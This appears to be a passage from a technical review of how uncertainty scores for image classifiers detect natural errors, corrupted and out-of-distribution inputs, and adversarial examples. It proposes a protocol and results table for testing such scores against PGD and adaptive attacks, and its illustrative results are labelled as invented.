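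The FD-Shifts benchmark uses six image datasets. It includes ordinary test images, new forms of familiar classes (such as new breeds), images with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths, and images from classes the network never learned, but no adversarial inputs. The table gives the AURC of MaxP and the Mahalanobis distance for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's internal representation lies from those of the training data.

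| Test images | MaxP | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.014 | 0.021 |
| Familiar classes, unfamiliar forms | 0.070 | 0.158 |
| Corrupted | 0.069 | 0.083 |
| New classes, from CIFAR-10 | 0.238 | 0.219 |
| New classes, from TinyImageNet | 0.255 | 0.222 |
| New classes, house numbers | 0.456 | 0.470 |

The distance score was best only on some new classes. No published method in the benchmark beat MaxP over the whole range of failures. MaxP or its dropout average was best or close to best on everything except new classes.

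Tied scores can also distort results, and they probably distorted several of the correlations in Ma and colleagues. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounded the top probability to exactly 1 on about 82% of images. MaxP's AUROC was 0.859 with those ties and 0.949 in 64-bit arithmetic. A tester who uses 32-bit arithmetic could therefore conclude that MaxP is much weaker than it is.

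### One score or two

The argument had gained support by 2026. *OODBench* (2026), a test of vision-language models, describes how OOD research has moved from detecting new classes towards detecting misclassified inputs. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, agree that evaluations should cover both kinds of failure but doubt that one score can handle both. Their system accepts a prediction only if the input passes an OOD threshold and the prediction passes a separate confidence threshold.

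They trained two networks on CIFAR-100, one normally and one with CutMix, a training method that pastes pieces of images together. CutMix improved the detection of MNIST digits as OOD inputs but made confidence a worse guide to errors on CIFAR-100 itself. To rank such systems, Li and colleagues propose a double-scoring F1:

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TA}{N_{\text{ID}}+N_{\text{acc}}},$$

where $TA$ is the number of correct predictions that the system accepts, $N_{\text{ID}}$ the number of in-distribution inputs, and $N_{\text{acc}}$ the number of inputs of any kind that it accepts. They report the highest value over all pairs of thresholds. Two scores can never do worse than one by this measure, because the search can always set one threshold so low that it rejects nothing. In their experiments, the second score helped considerably with OOD images very unlike the training data and only marginally with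 similar ones.

The joint measure still depends on the mixture of in-distribution and OOD images. Suppose a system accepts 880 correct and 20 wrong predictions out of 1,000 in-distribution images, along with 10% of the OOD images. With 1,000 OOD images, $F_1$ is $1760/2000=0.88$. With 5,000, it is $1760/2400=0.73$, although the system treats each kind of input the same way. The threshold search also uses the test labels, so the result is a best case that a deployed system may not reach.

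### Studies that report conditions separately

Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection*, kept matched and mismatched data apart. Their score, Rel-U, extends Gini by giving each pair of classes its own weight:

$$s(x)=\sum_{i,j} d_{ij}\,p_i(x)\,p_j(x).$$

The weighted score equals the Gini score when every off-diagonal weight is 1 and the diagonal is 0. Rel-U learns the weights from examples of right and wrong predictions. If a network often confuses cats with dogs but rarely confuses either with foxes, the cat-dog weight might be 1 and the cat-fox and dog-fox weights 0.2. A prediction of 0.5 cat, 0.4 dog and 0.1 fox then scores 0.44, and swapping the dog and fox probabilities lowers the score to 0.20. The Gini score is 0.58 for both predictions.

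In the matched-data experiment, the detector was tuned on part of the CIFAR-10 test set and evaluated on the rest. For a DenseNet-121 with standard training, a threshold that accepted 95% of correct predictions let through 18.3% of errors with Rel-U, 21.5% with a tuned version of Gini, and 32.7% with MaxP. AUROC was similar for all the methods, so Rel-U's advantage was confined to part of the ranking.

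The two mismatched tests used different validation data. For corrupted CIFAR-10 images, Dadalto and colleagues used only clean validation images, so the test measures how well the score handles a shift absent from the validation data. Rel-U still outperformed tuned Gini. For telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, they put images from both into the validation set, so that test measures how well the score can learn a known shift. If they had learned the weights from adversarial errors, Rel-U's weights could have reflected whichever class pairs the attack tended to produce.

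Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, reported results for standard and difficult conditions in separate tables. Their local robustness score measures how far a model's parameters can change before its prediction does. They compared it with seven other scores, six of them uncertainty measures, on 14 tabular datasets. With a naive Bayes classifier, local robustness ranked errors best on six datasets in the standard setting. It was best on nine when the classifier was trained on only 50 examples, with 20% of their feature values altered by random noise.

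Only four datasets appear in both lists of wins, so the set of datasets won changed more than the higher total suggests. The two tables also can't show how much each ranking deteriorated, because their measure averages accuracy over all rejection rates and the classifier itself got worse. On the nursery-school data, the value for 1 minus MaxP fell from 0.979 to 0.785, and some of that fall must come from the classifier's extra errors, whether or not the ranking got worse. Neither setting contains adversarial inputs.

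*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) comes closest to what a tester needs. It computes a consistency score by applying six mild changes to an image, such as a two-degree rotation and JPEG compression, and checking whether the label and confidence hold steady. A change can flip the label only if it moves the logits far enough to close the gap between the top two, and the unaltered output already shows that gap. Among clean images with similar gaps, the distance the logits moved barely predicted errors (AUROC 0.515).

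Kalita and Singh reported each condition separately on 14 networks trained for CIFAR-10. For detecting errors on clean images, MaxP had an AUROC of 0.920 and the consistency score's was 0.016 lower. They then ran PGD with a limit of 2/255 per pixel and measured how well each score separated attacked from clean images. Consistency reached 0.83 and MaxP 0.37, because MaxP tended to be higher on attacked images than on clean ones. Anyone who chose between the scores using the PGD result would pick the weaker one for natural errors. Kalita and Singh also wrote down their predictions before running the attacks, so they couldn't choose afterwards which attack to count.

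### A protocol for adversarial test data

The eight steps below are a synthesis, not a published standard. Steps that a study has already used include that study's name. The resampling in step 3, the shuffled perturbations in step 4 and the results table are proposals based on the calculations and experiments above.

1. Report the clean test set by itself. This stops a large number of attacks from drowning out the natural errors, and it follows the practice of Kalita and Singh. If the classifier makes too few errors for a stable result, train it again from several random starts and average the AUROCs. Ten networks with 99% accuracy make about 1,000 errors on the same 10,000 labelled images. Many of the errors will fall on the same images, so they carry less information than 1,000 independent ones, but they cost no extra labels. Repeated training also shows how much the result depends on one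 run. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a comparison of confidence and distance scores, lists its single training run as a limitation and declines to interpret the small differences between its best scores.

2. Report the attacked images by themselves, failed attacks included. A score that detects only the perturbation then has an AUROC of 0.5, as in the test by Ma and colleagues. An attack with a fixed size limit and a fixed number of steps works best, because successful and failed attacks then carry perturbations of similar size. If almost every attack succeeds, lower the limit until a few hundred fail. One trap remains: attacks tend to fail on images that the network classified confidently to begin with. So compute the score on the original images too, and check how well it predicts which attacks will succeed. If it does as well as the score on the attacked images, the result may say little about how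 the score responds to an attack.

3. Compare test sets at the same error share. Otherwise tau-b, average precision and AURC can change when the ranking doesn't. Suppose 8% of clean predictions are wrong, and 5,000 attacks succeed while 5,000 fail. Keep all the failed attacks and draw 435 of the successful ones at random, which brings the error share to 8%. Repeat the draw many times and average the results. AUROC within a single set doesn't need this correction.

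4. Add random changes of the same size. This shows whether the score reacts to any disturbance or only to one that an attack has aimed. Tuna, Catak and Eskil used Gaussian noise on a similar scale. A closer match is to take the attack's own pixel changes and shuffle their positions, which preserves both the total size and the largest single change, apart from any clipping at black or white. Size is still an imperfect match for effect. Kalita and Singh found that JPEG compression moved CIFAR-10 images about half as far as a brightness change did, yet flipped 21.7% of predictions compared with 2.8%. The noisy images therefore need their own count of errors.

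5. Vary the attack's strength and stopping rule. Without this, a tester can mistake the position where one attack happens to stop for a property of adversarial inputs in general. Run one attack that stops as soon as the label changes, and another that always finishes its steps, at three or more size limits. Kalita and Singh used 2, 4 and 8 out of 255. For the successful attacks, report the average gap between the two highest probabilities as well, because it shows how far past the boundary they went.

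6. Include an adaptive attack. Success against an ordinary attack doesn't show that a score will withstand someone who knows about it. If $J$ is the training loss and $u$ the uncertainty score, a simple version searches for the altered image $x'$ that maximises

   $$J(x',y)-\lambda\,u(x').$$

At $\lambda=0$ this is an ordinary attack, and larger values put more weight on making the prediction look certain. Kalita and Singh used the instability of the prediction in place of $u$, with $\lambda$ at 0, 1 and 5. The attack could evade their detector, but it changed far fewer labels. The useful figure is therefore the share of all attempts that succeed unflagged. If an ordinary attack succeeds 95% of the time and the score flags 90% of the successes, that share is 9.5%. If the adaptive version succeeds only 30% of the time but the score flags only 40% of the successes, it is 18%.

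7. Fix the threshold on clean validation data. A tester might choose the threshold that flags 5% of correct clean predictions and then leave it alone. This keeps the detector from learning the signature of the attack used in the test. Dadalto and colleagues tuned on clean images alone before testing on corrupted ones, and *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) takes the same approach to its threshold for OOD detection. The rule covers every other setting of the detector too, including learned weights.

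8. State the mixture behind any pooled figure. Give the numbers of natural errors, correct clean predictions, successful attacks and failed attacks. If the tester also gives the AUROC for each of the four pairings of errors with correct predictions, a reader can work out the pooled value for a different mixture.

### A results table and three ways it can turn out

A tester can fill in one copy of this table for each uncertainty score. The attack rows include failed attacks, and the last two columns use the threshold from step 7.

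| Test set | Inputs | Error share | AUROC | Average precision at the clean error share | Errors flagged | Correct predictions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | | | | | | |
| Clean with shuffled perturbations | | | | | | |
| Boundary-stopping attack | | | | | | |
| Fixed-step attack, small limit | | | | | | |
| Fixed-step attack, medium limit | | | | | | |
| Fixed-step attack, large limit | | | | | | |
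| Adaptive attack | | | | | | |
| Pooled (give the four counts) | | | | | | |

The next table gives invented results for three scores. The pooled row combines 9,200 correct clean predictions, 800 natural errors and 10,000 successful boundary-stopping attacks.

| Result | Score responds to errors | Score responds to perturbations | Score responds to closeness to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, clean | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
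| AUROC, fixed-step attack, small limit | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| AUROC, fixed-step attack, large limit | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Correct noisy images flagged | 6% | 70% | 7% |
| AUROC, pooled | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The pooled AUROC doesn't distinguish between these scores. The score that responds to perturbations reaches a pooled AUROC of 0.96 just by separating attacks from correct clean images with an AUROC of 0.99.

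An uncertainty score that responds to errors has roughly the same AUROC on the clean and attacked sets. This consistency justifies using the score on natural errors and on attacks like those in the test. Whether it can be trusted against an attacker who tries to fool the score itself depends on its results under adaptive attack.

If a score's AUROC is near 0.5 on every attacked set but its pooled value is high, the score is probably detecting perturbations. A high value in the noise row usually confirms this, but a low one doesn't rule it out, since the score might respond to the pattern an attack leaves but not to the same changes once they are shuffled. Such a score may still be useful for detecting attacks, but it shouldn't be used to choose which ordinary images people label first.

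MaxP is the metric most likely to produce the results in the last column. Testers can keep using it if they expect only natural errors, but they need another defence if they expect attackers.

### The case for and against adversarial test data

Adversarial images supply many labelled errors, and their difficulty is adjustable. An attack can move an image slightly closer to a decision boundary, whereas a tester can't find a natural version of the same photograph that does this. Each attacked image can also be compared with its clean original, so a difference in the uncertainty score can't come from the subject, lighting or background. These are advantages over a collection of unrelated hard photographs for finding out how a score works.

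Adversarial tests also matter where someone has a reason to cause errors, as in malware detection, but even there they can't replace ordinary data. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) compares sixteen confidence functions and finds that the best detector of malware need not be the best at ranking its own errors. On one dataset, no function's 400 most uncertain samples included more than a third of a month's errors on average. Nine of the sixteen removed correct detections faster than errors, so rejecting uncertain samples worsened the results on the rest. A test made only of attacks could miss this problem.

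Two of the objections to adversarial data are that its share of errors is artificial and that its cases near the decision boundary are easy to detect. Both concern how testers use the data, and testers can deal with them by reporting adversarial results separately, resampling the test set and using a range of attack strengths.

The weak resemblance of adversarial errors to natural ones is harder to fix, because no attack setting makes them representative of errors in ordinary use. Milder artificial changes have a similar problem. *ODP-Bench* (2025) evaluates ten methods of predicting a model's accuracy on unlabelled data, using 29 shifted test sets and 1,444 trained models. The methods worked on some shifts, such as synthetic corruptions, but not across the range of real-world ones. This evidence is indirect, because estimating accuracy is a different task from ranking errors, but it gives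 reason to doubt that success on artificial images will carry over to natural ones.

OOD scores are a poor way to separate these effects, because a high score gives little indication of whether an attack, a new class or something else produced it. In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), several detectors separated CIFAR-10 images from many kinds of unfamiliar input, but the scores for those kinds overlapped heavily. FGSM images scored closer to clean images than butterflies or handwritten digits did.

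A tester who wants to find natural errors should choose between scores using clean data, then check the choice on corrupted and naturally shifted data. Adversarial data is better for exposing a score's weaknesses than for choosing the best score. Failing on attacks that cause confident errors demonstrates a flaw, but passing shows only that the score handles those particular attacks. If attackers are a concern, clean and adversarial results should both count, and the tester should weight them by the threats the system faces rather than by how many images an attack can produce.
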